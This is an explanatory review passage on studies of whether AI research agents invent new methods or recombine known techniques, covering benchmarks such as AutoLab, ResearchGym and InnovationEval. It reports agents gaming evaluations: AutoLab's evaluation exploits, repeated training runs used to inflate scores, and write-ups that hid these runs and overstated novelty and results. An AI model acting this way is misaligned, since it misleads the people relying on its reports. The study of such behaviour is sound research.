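The hardest case is one of the solutions that Li and colleagues accepted as new. The task was to predict the next frame in short videos of drifting handwritten digits. An agent running Kimi K2.7 Code treated this as a motion problem, whereas an obvious approach is to train a network to output the brightness of every pixel. The agent's solution used optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image moves, to shift the pixels of an earlier frame, and then corrected the remaining errors.

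This is a different way of looking at the task, and it suits digits that keep their shape as they move. But researchers were already predicting video frames from estimated motion in the mid-2010s. Someone who knows that work might call the solution recombination, or just a published method applied to the kind of problem it was designed for. Li and colleagues sensibly ask whether a competent practitioner would recognise the core idea as a known technique, but the answer depends on which earlier work the practitioner knows.

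### Stacks of known techniques

The 36 tasks that Li and colleagues used come from *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers and engineers contributed them, drawing on problems from their own work. Fifteen tasks are about making ordinary software faster, ten are puzzles, seven involve developing machine-learning models and four involve programming GPUs. Each comes with a working but poor baseline and a human-written reference solution that the agent never sees.

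Li and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task, using Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. Each trial lasted two to 12 hours. The researchers kept the highest-scoring trial for each model and task, which left 252 solutions.

A language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the baseline with the final code, read the agent's record of its experiments and put each solution into one of eight categories.

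| Category | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changed only numbers | Adjusted the size and length of a fine-tuning run for an image generator |
| Training signal or data | Changed what the model learns from | Gave a model partial credit when training it on visual mathematics |
| Structural swap | Replaced a naive algorithm with a textbook one | Added an index to a search engine |
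| Stacking | Combined several known optimisations | Added an index and about 11 other improvements to the same search engine |
| Search and hard-code | Searched for an answer and wrote it into the program | Listed the bits to flip in a network |
| Evaluation exploit | Took advantage of how the test works | Worked out the test inputs in advance |
| New approach | Used an idea outside the task's standard methods | Predicted video from motion |
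| Other | Left the work incomplete, or did something hard to classify | – |

Stacking was the largest category for every model and accounted for 111 of the 252 solutions (44.0%). Only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as new after the researchers reviewed the judge's candidates by hand. Another 16 (6.3%) were evaluation exploits.

The search-engine task is an example of stacking. The baseline was a slow program for ranking documents by how well they match a query. One GPT-5.5 agent added an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so the program no longer had to search them all. A Claude agent did the same in its first round, then spent over 20 more rounds adding caches, precomputed scores and other standard tricks. Both solutions got full marks.

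The distinction between a swap and a stack is inconsistent. Under the written rule, two or more optimisations count as stacking, but in the explanation of the GPT-5.5 example, anything under three is a swap. The 44.0% could therefore change with a different reading of the rule, though the number of new methods would stay the same.

Apart from the video solution, the new methods were for a circuit and an attack on a neural network.

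The circuit had to sort four two-bit numbers using reversible gates. Such gates never erase information, so a circuit that stores intermediate results on spare wires needs extra gates to set those wires back to zero. The baseline used 128 gates and the human reference used 88. An agent running GLM-5.2 designed a way to compare two numbers and determine which is larger without spare wires. Its comparator used gates that swap the values on two wires when a third is on, first to separate the information and then to restore it. The agent combined this with algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing logical functions.

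In the attack task, the agent has to ruin a small image classifier by changing as few bits as possible in its roughly 77,000 parameters. The classifier sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories, and the attack succeeds once accuracy falls below 12%, close to random guessing. The baseline changes 95 bits and the human reference changes 40. Attackers normally use gradients to find the most influential parameters. An agent running LongCat 2.0 identified the batch normalisation layers as a bottleneck. These layers rescale whole groups of signals at once, so changing a few bits there disrupts everything that passes through. However, a GPT-5.5 agent scored 0.99 out of 1 with the usual gradient-based search, so the idea wasn't necessary for a high score.

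None of the three agents invented a new basic technique. Li and colleagues point out that each had an insight into its task and used familiar components in a way that doesn't follow from standard approaches. Only the video solution is a new way of training a model, which makes it the only new method among the 49 solutions to the model-development tasks. The three solutions came from models at different points in the overall ranking, and none came from the top-ranked model, Opus 4.7. Three cases are too few, though, to show which models are more inventive.

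The count could be too low. The judge had instructions to choose a familiar category when in doubt, and the researchers reviewed only the solutions it had marked as new, so they would not have caught a new method that it mistook for stacking. The analysis also left out each model's two lower-scoring trials on a task, and one of these might have contained a new idea that scored below a well-executed standard solution.

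The count could also be too high. The judge's instructions illustrate reframing a problem with the example of turning a bit-flip attack into an analysis of which weight would make the network collapse if it were zero. LongCat's solution closely resembles this example, which may have made the judge more likely to accept it. The video solution also has precedents.

The choice of tasks probably matters more than either source of error. Xu and colleagues label eight of the 15 software tasks as classic problems with well-known techniques. An agent asked to speed up encryption does well by using the processor's built-in encryption instructions, so it has little reason to look for anything new. The 1.2% therefore mostly reflects what agents submit when known techniques are enough.

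### Distance from human designs

Yang and colleagues chose six machine-learning tasks on which people had set the record between 2022 and 2026, such as identifying bird species and forecasting the weather. They judged how new a solution was by measuring how far it was from published ones, rather than by asking a judge.

They collected 327 entries from the human leaderboards, along with the papers and any available code. Language-model agents described each method, grouped steps with the same purpose into modules, and listed the options that human methods had used for each module. Human experts reviewed the result and requested revisions until they accepted it. The modules and their options form a task's design space, and a method's coordinate is the list of options it uses, one for each module.

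The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. An agent's method *a* gets the distance to the nearest method *h* in the human collection *H*:

d(a, H) = the smallest value, over all h in H, of the number of modules in which a and h differ

Suppose the bird task had four modules and only two human methods.

| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
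|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| Input | Whole photo | Whole photo and close-up of the head | Whole photo and close-up of the head |
| Loss | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Prediction | One model | Average of several models | Average of several models |

The agent's method differs from A in two modules and from B in one, so its distance is 1. It is also a pure recombination, because every choice in it comes from A or B.

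If the agent also replaces the loss with one that neither human method uses, the distance rises to 2. But the new loss fits the existing module, so Yang and colleagues would add it to the list of options and still count the method as inside the human design space. A method falls outside only if it can't be described with the modules, for example because it first builds a three-dimensional model of the bird. A very good new loss function could therefore be an important invention and still be inside the space.

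The distance also doesn't measure tuning, because the coordinates leave out settings and minor code details. It weights every module equally, so replacing the whole network counts as much as averaging a few predictions.

Six agents attempted each task twice, once with access to the human papers and code and once without, giving 72 configurations. Each agent had up to 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten successive solutions. Five of the agents were coding tools from AI companies, and three of those were Claude Code with different models. The sixth, MLEvolve, is a research scaffold.

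Of the methods the agents produced, 45.3% had the same coordinate in the design space as a human method, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in a single module. Only 23 methods (3.2%) fell outside the design space.

A better measure of reuse is the share of individual choices that had appeared in the human collection, which was 95.3% among the methods inside the space. Yang and colleagues don't report how many methods contained at least one choice from the remaining 4.7%. If every method had six modules, those unseen choices could be concentrated in fewer than 5% of the methods or spread across as many as 28%. And a choice missing from 327 leaderboard entries may still be common elsewhere in the literature.

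Agents also kept returning to the same designs. Half of the configurations covered no more than three or four distinct coordinates, although each could submit ten solutions. Agents seem to have worked mostly from memory, since only two of the 60 configurations with internet access searched for existing methods for the task. When agents were given the human papers and code, they opened 5.4% of them. Access to this material improved the best score in 20 of 36 comparisons and lowered it in 15.

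MLEvolve's methods were much further from human designs than the other agents' methods. More than half differed from the nearest human method in at least three modules, and only 16.4% differed in at most one, compared with 68.1% to 98.8% for the other agents. MLEvolve ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as OpenAI's Codex, so an agent's closeness to human designs depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Despite its greater distance from human designs, MLEvolve had the worst average rank of the six agents.

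Ten configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on one task, recognising emotions in text. The best method in each of the ten used ensembling, which may explain some of the lead, as with AIRA_2's records. None reached the human record with a method from outside the design space. But 12.0% of the choices in these ten methods did not appear in the human collection, compared with 4.7% across all methods. With only ten methods, that could be a coincidence, though it suggests that the most successful methods weren't simply the most conventional.

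### What agents try along the way

Tian and colleagues classified individual experiments, because a finished solution doesn't show which ideas the agent tried and dropped. They gave agents six published algorithms for recommender systems, which predict what people will want to click on, watch or buy. Each agent had 12 hours and one H200 GPU to improve an algorithm, without internet access. If it stopped early, the software prompted it to continue.

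The researchers tested three models in three scaffolds, which made seven workable combinations, and ran each three times per task. Agents' average results over the three runs beat the baseline in 35 of 42 cases. The average improvement across all 42 was 16.1%.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models tested, divided the agents' records into 4,425 experiments, each centred on a command that trained or evaluated a model, and labelled the kind of change in each. Ensembling accounted for 59.0% of the experiments, tuning for 26.2% and changes to the training procedure, such as a different learning-rate schedule, for 6.6%. The remaining 8.3% changed the algorithm by introducing new input features (4.2%) or by changing the model's architecture (3.1%) or training objective (1.0%).

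The proportions varied a lot between agents.

| Model and scaffold | Experiments | Ensembling | Tuning | Changes to the algorithm | Average gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 405 | 83.2% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 809 | 34.0% | 56.9% | 2.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminus-2 | 617 | 65.3% | 23.0% | 9.9% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Codex | 552 | 55.6% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
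| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Terminus-2 | 1,347 | 65.6% | 16.9% | 8.5% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Code | 396 | 61.9% | 18.7% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Terminus-2 | 299 | 53.2% | 22.7% | 16.0% | 1.4% |

Improvement was largest for the two agents that changed the algorithm least often and smallest for the one that changed it most often. This doesn't show that algorithmic changes are harmful, since there are only seven agents and the last one's average is low partly because of a bad result on a single task. Tian and colleagues also report that solutions with higher novelty ratings brought larger improvements. But the table shows that agents could get large gains on these tasks with very few changes to the algorithm.

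Tian and colleagues conclude that tuning, training strategies and ensembling largely drive the gains. Their evidence can't establish this, because they counted how often agents tried each kind of change, not how much it helped. The count also doesn't measure effort, since ensembling takes up a larger share of the experiments than of the time. An agent can average saved predictions in many different proportions within minutes, while a new architecture usually means training a model again.

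In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.8 was improving HSTU, an algorithm that predicts a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. A series of adjustments to tuning and training strategies raised the validation score from 0.0677 to 0.0700 at best, a gain of 3.4%. Under the same conditions, a single algorithmic experiment that gave HSTU information about the content of the products raised the score to 0.0722, a gain of 6.6%.

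But adding product information is a familiar idea in recommender systems, so the better experiment was still recombination. The 8.3% includes any change to features, architecture or objective, whether or not it was new.

To test whether a lack of good ideas limited agents' performance, Tian and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries. Its scores were on average 14.2% higher than without the library. When it had to brainstorm eight ideas of its own and select two or three in each round, its scores barely changed on most tasks and fell by 8.1% on one.

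This suggests that the agent could implement better ideas than it came up with. GPT-4o did not consistently benefit from human ideas on MLRC-Bench, perhaps because it was a much weaker programmer. The AutoRSE evidence comes from only one model, with three runs per condition. Most of the average gain came from three of the six tasks, and scores on one of those varied widely between runs under the same conditions.

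### Do human competitors invent more?

People who enter machine-learning contests may also mostly recombine known techniques. If so, a low rate of invention doesn't set agents apart from humans.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) offers some support for this. It used a language model to extract the technologies named in 4,419 descriptions of Kaggle solutions, mainly from winning and other top teams. The most frequent included EfficientNet (a published image network), LightGBM (a standard tool for data in tables), data augmentation (making altered copies of training examples) and ensembling. The paper acknowledges that naming a technique doesn't prove it made a solution succeed. A list of known technologies would also miss a new idea that had no name yet.

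The reference solutions in AutoLab are also often conventional. Xu and colleagues describe the human solution to the bit-flip task as a method from a 2025 paper, and the one for scheduling processor instructions as list scheduling, a textbook technique. Neither would count as new under Li and colleagues' rules.

Yang and colleagues' study can't settle the matter because the human methods define the design space and so all lie inside it. A fair comparison would measure how much each human method differed from earlier ones, and many might differ from an earlier one by only a single module.

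In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored humans and agents on the same scale. All three had worked on MLRC-Bench, but here they used ten Kaggle contests from MLE-bench because each had between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks, which contain competitors' code. They ran GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-32B for up to eight hours per trial.

A language model first summarises the solution, and the software finds the human notebooks with the most similar summaries. GPT-5 then compares the solution with these notebooks on six aspects, including the core algorithm, how the data is represented and how the problem is broken down. The solution counts as different on an aspect only if it differs from all of these notebooks. The result is a novelty score from 0 to 4.

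Bhushan and colleagues also scored medal-level notebooks that people had submitted after the contests ended. They compared each one only with notebooks from before its submission date.

| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Humans, bronze level | 0.29 |
| Humans, silver level | 0.52 |
| Humans, gold level | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B in the AIRA-Dojo scaffold | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 |
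| Agents' solutions to a different contest | 2.39 |

GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as the gold-level humans and was ahead of them on nine of the ten contests. Qwen3-32B's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the humans' scores. The human scores were all near the bottom of the scale, which supports the objection, since even very good solutions to these contests usually stay close to what others have tried.

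The last row is a control. Bhushan and colleagues took solutions that agents had written for one contest and scored them against notebooks from a contest with a different type of data, such as images instead of text. They were useless for the second contest but got the highest novelty score. The researchers argue that GPT-5's much lower score on its actual tasks shows that it wasn't just producing irrelevant solutions. That seems right, but the control also shows that the scale measures how much a solution differs from other people's work, not whether it contains a good idea.

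The human group's low scores are weak evidence of how inventive the original winners were. Many of the best teams keep their code private during a contest, and the notebooks in this group date from afterwards, when their authors could read the winners' explanations. Some of the notebooks probably reached gold level by following a published solution.

The selection of solutions also favours the agents. The human notebooks all reached medal level, while only about 21% of GPT-5's trials did. A failed solution may look original because others knew to avoid its approach. A fairer comparison would include only the agents' medal-winning solutions or add unsuccessful human ones.

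A method can also score high without being new to machine learning, because the comparison covers only Kaggle notebooks for the same contest. A technique from a published paper counts as new if none of those notebooks uses it.

The study only partly answers the objection. It shows that successful people also stay close to existing solutions in engineering contests, so agents' reliance on recombination there is not evidence that they are less inventive than humans. But it leaves open whether people do the same in research competitions, where standard methods are not enough. Nobody has applied Li and colleagues' categories to the winners of research competitions, so the human equivalent of the 1.2% is unknown.

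Among the human notebooks, average novelty rose with the level of the medal, but GPT-5's solutions were more novel than those of any human group and usually won no medal. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 solutions that were among both the most novel and the least successful. In 87% of cases the agent refined the approach instead of abandoning it, and the typical refinement didn't improve the score.

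Agents also did most of their exploring early. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, proposals for a fundamentally different approach fell from about 75% of the recorded behaviour at the start of a trial to about 25% at the end, while adjustments to the current approach rose from about 15% to more than half. In one trial on identifying cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 moved from a conventional approach to one that got the highest possible novelty score. It then spent the rest of the trial refining that approach, and its accuracy stayed the same for six solutions in a row.

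## Matching methods from papers the agent has not seen

Agents rarely submit new methods, but on most of the tasks where researchers have checked, an agent could score well without one. A stricter test uses a problem for which researchers have recently found a better method. The testers withhold that method, give the agent the researchers' starting point, and compare its improvement with theirs. Because a better method is known to exist, a lack of room for improvement can't explain why an agent falls short.

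To build such a test, the testers pick a paper with public code and a measurable result. They delete the paper's own method from the code but keep the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods the paper compared it with. The strongest older method becomes the baseline, and the paper's method plays the role of the top human solution in a contest. *ResearchGym*, a set of five such tasks, also put the deleted methods back to check that its version of the code reproduced the published scores, then checked by hand that the starting code contained no hints.

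The agent gets full marks for any method that gains as much as the paper's, even if it's a different method. A method that gains a third as much has a gap closure of 33.

Matching a published paper is a hard standard because published papers are selected for success. Other groups may have tried to improve on the same baseline, failed and published nothing. ResearchGym takes its five papers from an even more selective pool, the 1,387 papers that leading conferences had chosen for talks or other distinctions. An agent that falls short of such a paper could still be doing as well as a typical researcher given the same problem and time. To find out, testers would have to give the task to researchers who had not read the paper.

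### Keeping the answer out of the model's memory

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cut-off. If a test uses a paper published before then, the model may have been trained on it, and the test has the same weakness as a contest whose solution is already public. These tests go out of date quickly, because a paper published after one model's cut-off will probably be in the training data of its successor.

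ResearchGym uses papers from 2025 conferences, which probably came out after the training cut-off of GPT-5, the model in its main experiments. But conference papers often circulate as preprints months earlier, so the conference date can make a paper look newer than it is. ResearchGym lets agents search the web, but limits the search to material from before October 2024 and blocks 160 web addresses connected with the papers. In InnovationEval, a newer test from the research organisation Epoch AI, agents have no internet access.

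Testers can also check the record of an agent's actions for signs of memory. Owen reports that GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", the abbreviation of the method that InnovationEval withholds. Astra's final write-up never mentioned SDPO, so someone who read only the write-up might have thought the agent invented the method.

Such evidence can show that a model has learned about the paper, but its absence can't rule this out, because a model might use a partly memorized idea without ever naming it.

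### The method that InnovationEval withholds

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. Post-training improves a language model that has already learned from large amounts of general text.

The usual approach is to sample several attempts at a question from the model, score each one automatically and train the model to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO, the established method that Hübotter and colleagues wanted to beat, calculates the credit for an attempt as its score minus the group's average. Suppose the model writes four programs and one passes its tests, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The passing program gets a credit of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Every token in a program gets the same credit, so training discourages the whole failed program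 even if only one line was wrong. If all four programs fail, every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

SDPO also uses the feedback that explains a failure, such as an error message. After the model has written an answer, the software shows the same model the question together with the feedback. It then calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer. The credit for a token is:

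credit = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the model gave a token a probability of 80% before seeing the error message and 20% after, the credit is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. A token whose probability stays the same gets a credit of 0. The same model produces both probabilities, so no separate teacher model is needed, and the correction falls mainly on the tokens where it went wrong. If a task returns only a score, a successful attempt at the same question can serve as feedback on the failed ones.

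This adds little computing time, because the model only rereads its answer instead of writing a new one. When Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a set of programming problems, it solved 48.8% of them with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. GRPO sometimes does better. After five hours of training on biology questions, for example, it scored 59.9% and SDPO scored 56.8%.

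SDPO suits a test of invention because it is a small change to existing code. A programmer can implement it by replacing the part of a GRPO program that calculates credit. Training one model to match another's predictions, known as distillation, was already a standard technique. The new idea was to train a model to match the predictions it makes when it is also shown feedback. An agent could match SDPO without building a large system, but it needed an equally good idea and the skill to make it work.

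### What agents found without the paper

Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The agents had to do the whole project themselves, including proposing ideas, running experiments and deciding when to stop.

Of the two, only Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous count, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Scores in this kind of training tend to rise with time, so a slow method can look better because it ran for longer. When Owen's team compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

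Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, although the agent reported one.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training). The agents' records show they both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol left them out. Owen thinks this was probably reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score at the expense of the real goal, but it is unclear how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

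In their write-ups, the agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where an agent's own reasoning showed that it had built on that work. Their statements weren't directly false, but they left out what a reader would most need to know. Anyone using such an agent for research would have to check all of its results, which takes away much of the benefit.

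### Agents that already knew the method

AI companies released newer models before Epoch AI finished its report. The training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised details of it. Epoch AI tested them anyway, to see whether an agent that already knew the method could implement it.

Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results, then submitted a method whose main claimed novelty contributed little to the score. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of the three agents matched the original SDPO's score.

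Owen concludes that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. The run with the supplied paper is the best evidence for this, because an agent may remember a paper incompletely. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO trains more steadily with two modifications, one of which is to use a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions as the teacher instead of the current version. An agent with the full text would have these details, but one that remembered only the main idea might see it fail and abandon it, which could be what happened to Fable 5.1.

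Even so, the original score is hard to match because Hübotter and colleagues searched systematically for the best settings. An agent could understand the method perfectly and still fall short because it tuned the settings less well.

The results also do not show that ideas are unimportant. Astra, which recalled the method, scored highest, while the two models that had to invent one gained little or nothing. Astra is also newer than the other two, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead came from recall and how much from greater ability.

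InnovationEval's main limitation is that it has used only one target paper. SDPO may be unusually hard to think of, or its baseline may be unusually hard to beat. Two failures on one problem can't show whether these agents would match one paper in five or one in fifty. Epoch AI plans to expand the test and will need new papers, since future models will probably know SDPO as well.

### Five papers in ResearchGym

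ResearchGym tests older models on more problems. Its five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which usually test the method on different datasets or in different settings. The agent should concentrate on one primary sub-task in each task. (*InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks on language-model research, uses an unrelated platform that is also called ResearchGym.)

In the main experiment, an agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times. Each run had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use. The table gives one measure from each primary sub-task, and higher is better for all.

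| Task | Measure | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Baseline | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | Accuracy (%) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | F1 score (%) | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Finding the text that matches an image | Correct first results (%) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
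| Explaining predictions about time series | CPD (A) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reinforcement learning from generated experience | Average return | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The agent beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its average scores are especially low because runs without a valid result count as 0, and two of the three runs on materials-science text had no valid result.

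ResearchGym's own summary score makes the results look better than they are. It divides the agent's score by that of the paper's method, and the best runs on each task average 0.76. On the task about learning new categories, the best run gets 0.94, but resubmitting the baseline would have earned about 0.99. The paper's method was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, and the agent's best run was 6.3 points less accurate, so its gap closure in accuracy is about −500.

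The agent's only success was in explaining time-series predictions, where it beat a method from an ICML 2025 Spotlight paper. ICML is a leading conference and gives Spotlights to a small share of papers. The task has two main measures. On the one in the table, the agent's lead over the paper's method was more than eight times that method's lead over the baseline. On the other, the agent scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the paper's method (0.602). Averaged over the two measures, the agent was 11.5% better than the baseline and 7% better than the paper's method. This is impressive for a 12-hour run but not a clear win, and the other two runs on the same task didn't beat the baseline.

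### Whether ideas or execution held the agents back

Across runs, agents kept proposing variations of the same idea under different names. In more than 20 runs on learning new categories, every method added a small set of trainable parameters (a technique called LoRA) and penalised changes to whatever mattered for the old categories. ResearchGym suggests that agents settle on an approach early, often influenced by the baseline code, and then make only local changes.

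The human researchers sometimes built on existing techniques too. SD-LoRA, the withheld method for learning new categories, is itself a form of LoRA. For explaining time series, the paper's method and most of the agents' methods were variations on Integrated Gradients, an established technique. On these two tasks, agents often tried approaches related to the papers' methods, but only one of their six runs in the main experiment beat the baseline.

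To test whether the GPT-5 agent failed for lack of ideas or because of poor execution, ResearchGym gave it a short description of each paper's central idea, without code or settings. No run with such a hint beat the baseline on its primary sub-task. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent's plan showed that it understood the idea, which was to train a generator of artificial experience. But its generator never produced any, and the agent scored 71, far below the 1,407 it reached without a hint. On the time-series explanation task, the run with a hint produced no valid result for the primary sub-task.

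ResearchGym concludes that execution is the stronger bottleneck, which agrees with the InnovationEval runs in which the agent knew the method. The hints may still have helped. Hinted runs averaged 0.53 on ResearchGym's summary scale and completed 56% of the sub-tasks, compared with 0.39 and 26.5% for ordinary runs. But there was only one hinted run per task, so either difference could be luck.

When the best run on each task got another 12 hours and another $10, the agent mostly made repeated attempts without improving. A tool for running experiments in parallel made results worse. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

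Commercial coding agents had similar difficulties, even with 24 hours and $20 per run. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, was better at debugging and averaged 0.62 on ResearchGym's scale. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, averaged 0.24 because it produced no valid primary result on three of the five tasks. Claude Code did best on learning new categories, scoring 0.985, roughly level with the baseline, but it also showed signs of subtle reward hacking. Both models came out after all five papers, so they may have read about the withheld methods in training, though it did not help them much if they had.

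### Questions from unpublished papers

The surest way to test an agent on a paper it has not seen is to use an unpublished one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use.

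The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. An accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), describes where the agents went wrong. They proposed some directions that impressed the human experts, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When automated reviews pointed out many of the same weaknesses that the human experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

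This evidence is more about research judgement than about beating a baseline, and it has limits. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although a check with a second model and scaffold produced the same kinds of failure. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first approach.

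Agents do much better when the problem is fixed and they get a score as feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight new tasks remain unreleased to keep them out of training data. The model chooses the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. This removes most of the execution problems that held agents back in ResearchGym. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the best attempt serves as the reference.

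Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computing as the expert to reach the same score. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores on these tasks have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months, and that progress has not accelerated.

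## Novelty as judged by language models and measured effectiveness

Running an experiment is the surest way to find out whether an idea works, but it takes time and computing power. Many studies therefore ask a language model to rate agents' ideas, often for novelty. These ratings are a useful substitute for experiments only if they predict experimental results.

"Novelty" has at least three meanings: how new an idea sounds to a judge who reads about it, how far a solution is from a particular set of earlier ones (as in Yang and colleagues' design-space distance), and whether a solution brings a gain that earlier methods do not.

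A solution can be novel in one of these senses and not in the others. An agent can set a record by averaging five copies of a published network, which is a familiar method. An agent that trains an image classifier on shuffled pixels may produce a solution unlike any earlier one, but the classifier will be useless. A textbook technique under a new name can sound original to a judge who doesn't recognise it.

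### What o1's ratings predicted

Zhang and colleagues compared a judge's ratings with test results for every working solution on MLRC-Bench that had a test score. The best agent on this benchmark closed only 9.3% of the gap to the top human solutions. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, first explained the idea behind each solution. The researchers had told the agents to comment their code in detail to help o1 explain the ideas faithfully.

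o1 then rated each idea from 1 to 5 on validity, clarity, rigour, generalisability and innovativeness. It did this under two conditions. In one, it saw only the description of the task and the explanation of the idea, and in the other it also saw the code.

The researchers compared these ratings with each solution's test score (its effectiveness), running time and length. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the solutions by each of two measures and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

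When o1 was given the code, the correlation between its innovativeness ratings and measured effectiveness was −0.06. Hiding the code made little difference. Solutions that o1 rated as innovative did no better on the test than those it rated as routine.

o1 often rated the agents' solutions favourably, even though the agents generally did worse than the baseline on the measured qualities. Its ratings for the five models also overlapped so much that they barely distinguished the models.

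### How much a correlation near zero shows

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such ratings are not a reliable substitute for measured results. Their evidence supports this for o1 and these solutions, but is weaker on whether new ideas improve performance.

Most solutions scored close to the baseline, which left little difference in scores to predict. On product recommendation and meta-learning, for example, the best trials of all five models scored almost the same as the baseline. When solutions differ by less than the noise, their order is mostly chance, and even a perfect judge could not reliably predict it.

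The correlation also pools all seven tasks. Agents scored well on the rainfall task and badly on tasks where almost nothing they tried helped. Such differences between tasks can hide a relation that holds within each task.

o1's other ratings were weak predictors too. Valid and rigorous ideas ought to score higher, so the problem probably lies at least partly in the judge or the narrow range of scores, and not only in the link between innovation and results. o1 was also rating explanations that it had written itself, which may have made routine code sound more purposeful than it was.

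A low correlation between judged novelty and measured effectiveness could mean that the judge fails to identify new ideas, or that it identifies them but they rarely help. Bhushan and colleagues separated these possibilities in their study of Kaggle contests.

Three annotators labelled 300 attempts by how much each differed from the same agent's earlier attempts, on a scale from 0 (a routine change, such as a new learning rate) to 4 (a transformation). GPT-5's ratings on the same scale had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human labels, compared with 0.64 for the best method based on text similarity alone and 0.54 for GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model.

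GPT-5 could therefore recognise this kind of novelty fairly well, but more novel attempts didn't score higher. Bhushan and colleagues correlated the change in novelty from one attempt to the next with the change in score. The correlation was −0.02 for the GPT-5 agent, between −0.03 and 0.06 for two agents running Qwen3-32B, and −0.11 for human competitors.

This is better evidence than the −0.06 figure that novelty and results are separate, because the researchers checked the judge against human judgments. But it only measures immediate effects, and a new approach may need several rounds of refinement before it overtakes a well-tuned old one.

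### A study that found a strong correlation

Tian and colleagues found the opposite with recommender systems. Three language-model judges rated the novelty of each final solution from 0 to 4. Across the 42 combinations of agent and task, the average rating and the average improvement over the baseline had a Pearson correlation of 0.79. Pearson's correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but it measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

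The judges, however, were told to rate how far a solution departed from the agent's starting code and to disregard whether it was original in the literature. Minor tuning scores 0, rearranging existing components scores 1, and adding standard components, such as an ensemble, scores 2. A score of 4 requires a substantial change, for example to the training objective or the way the problem is set up. The average score was 2.42.

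When Tian and colleagues gave an agent their library of published ideas, the agent's average novelty rating rose from 2.41 to 3.17. An agent can raise its rating on this scale by copying a published method.

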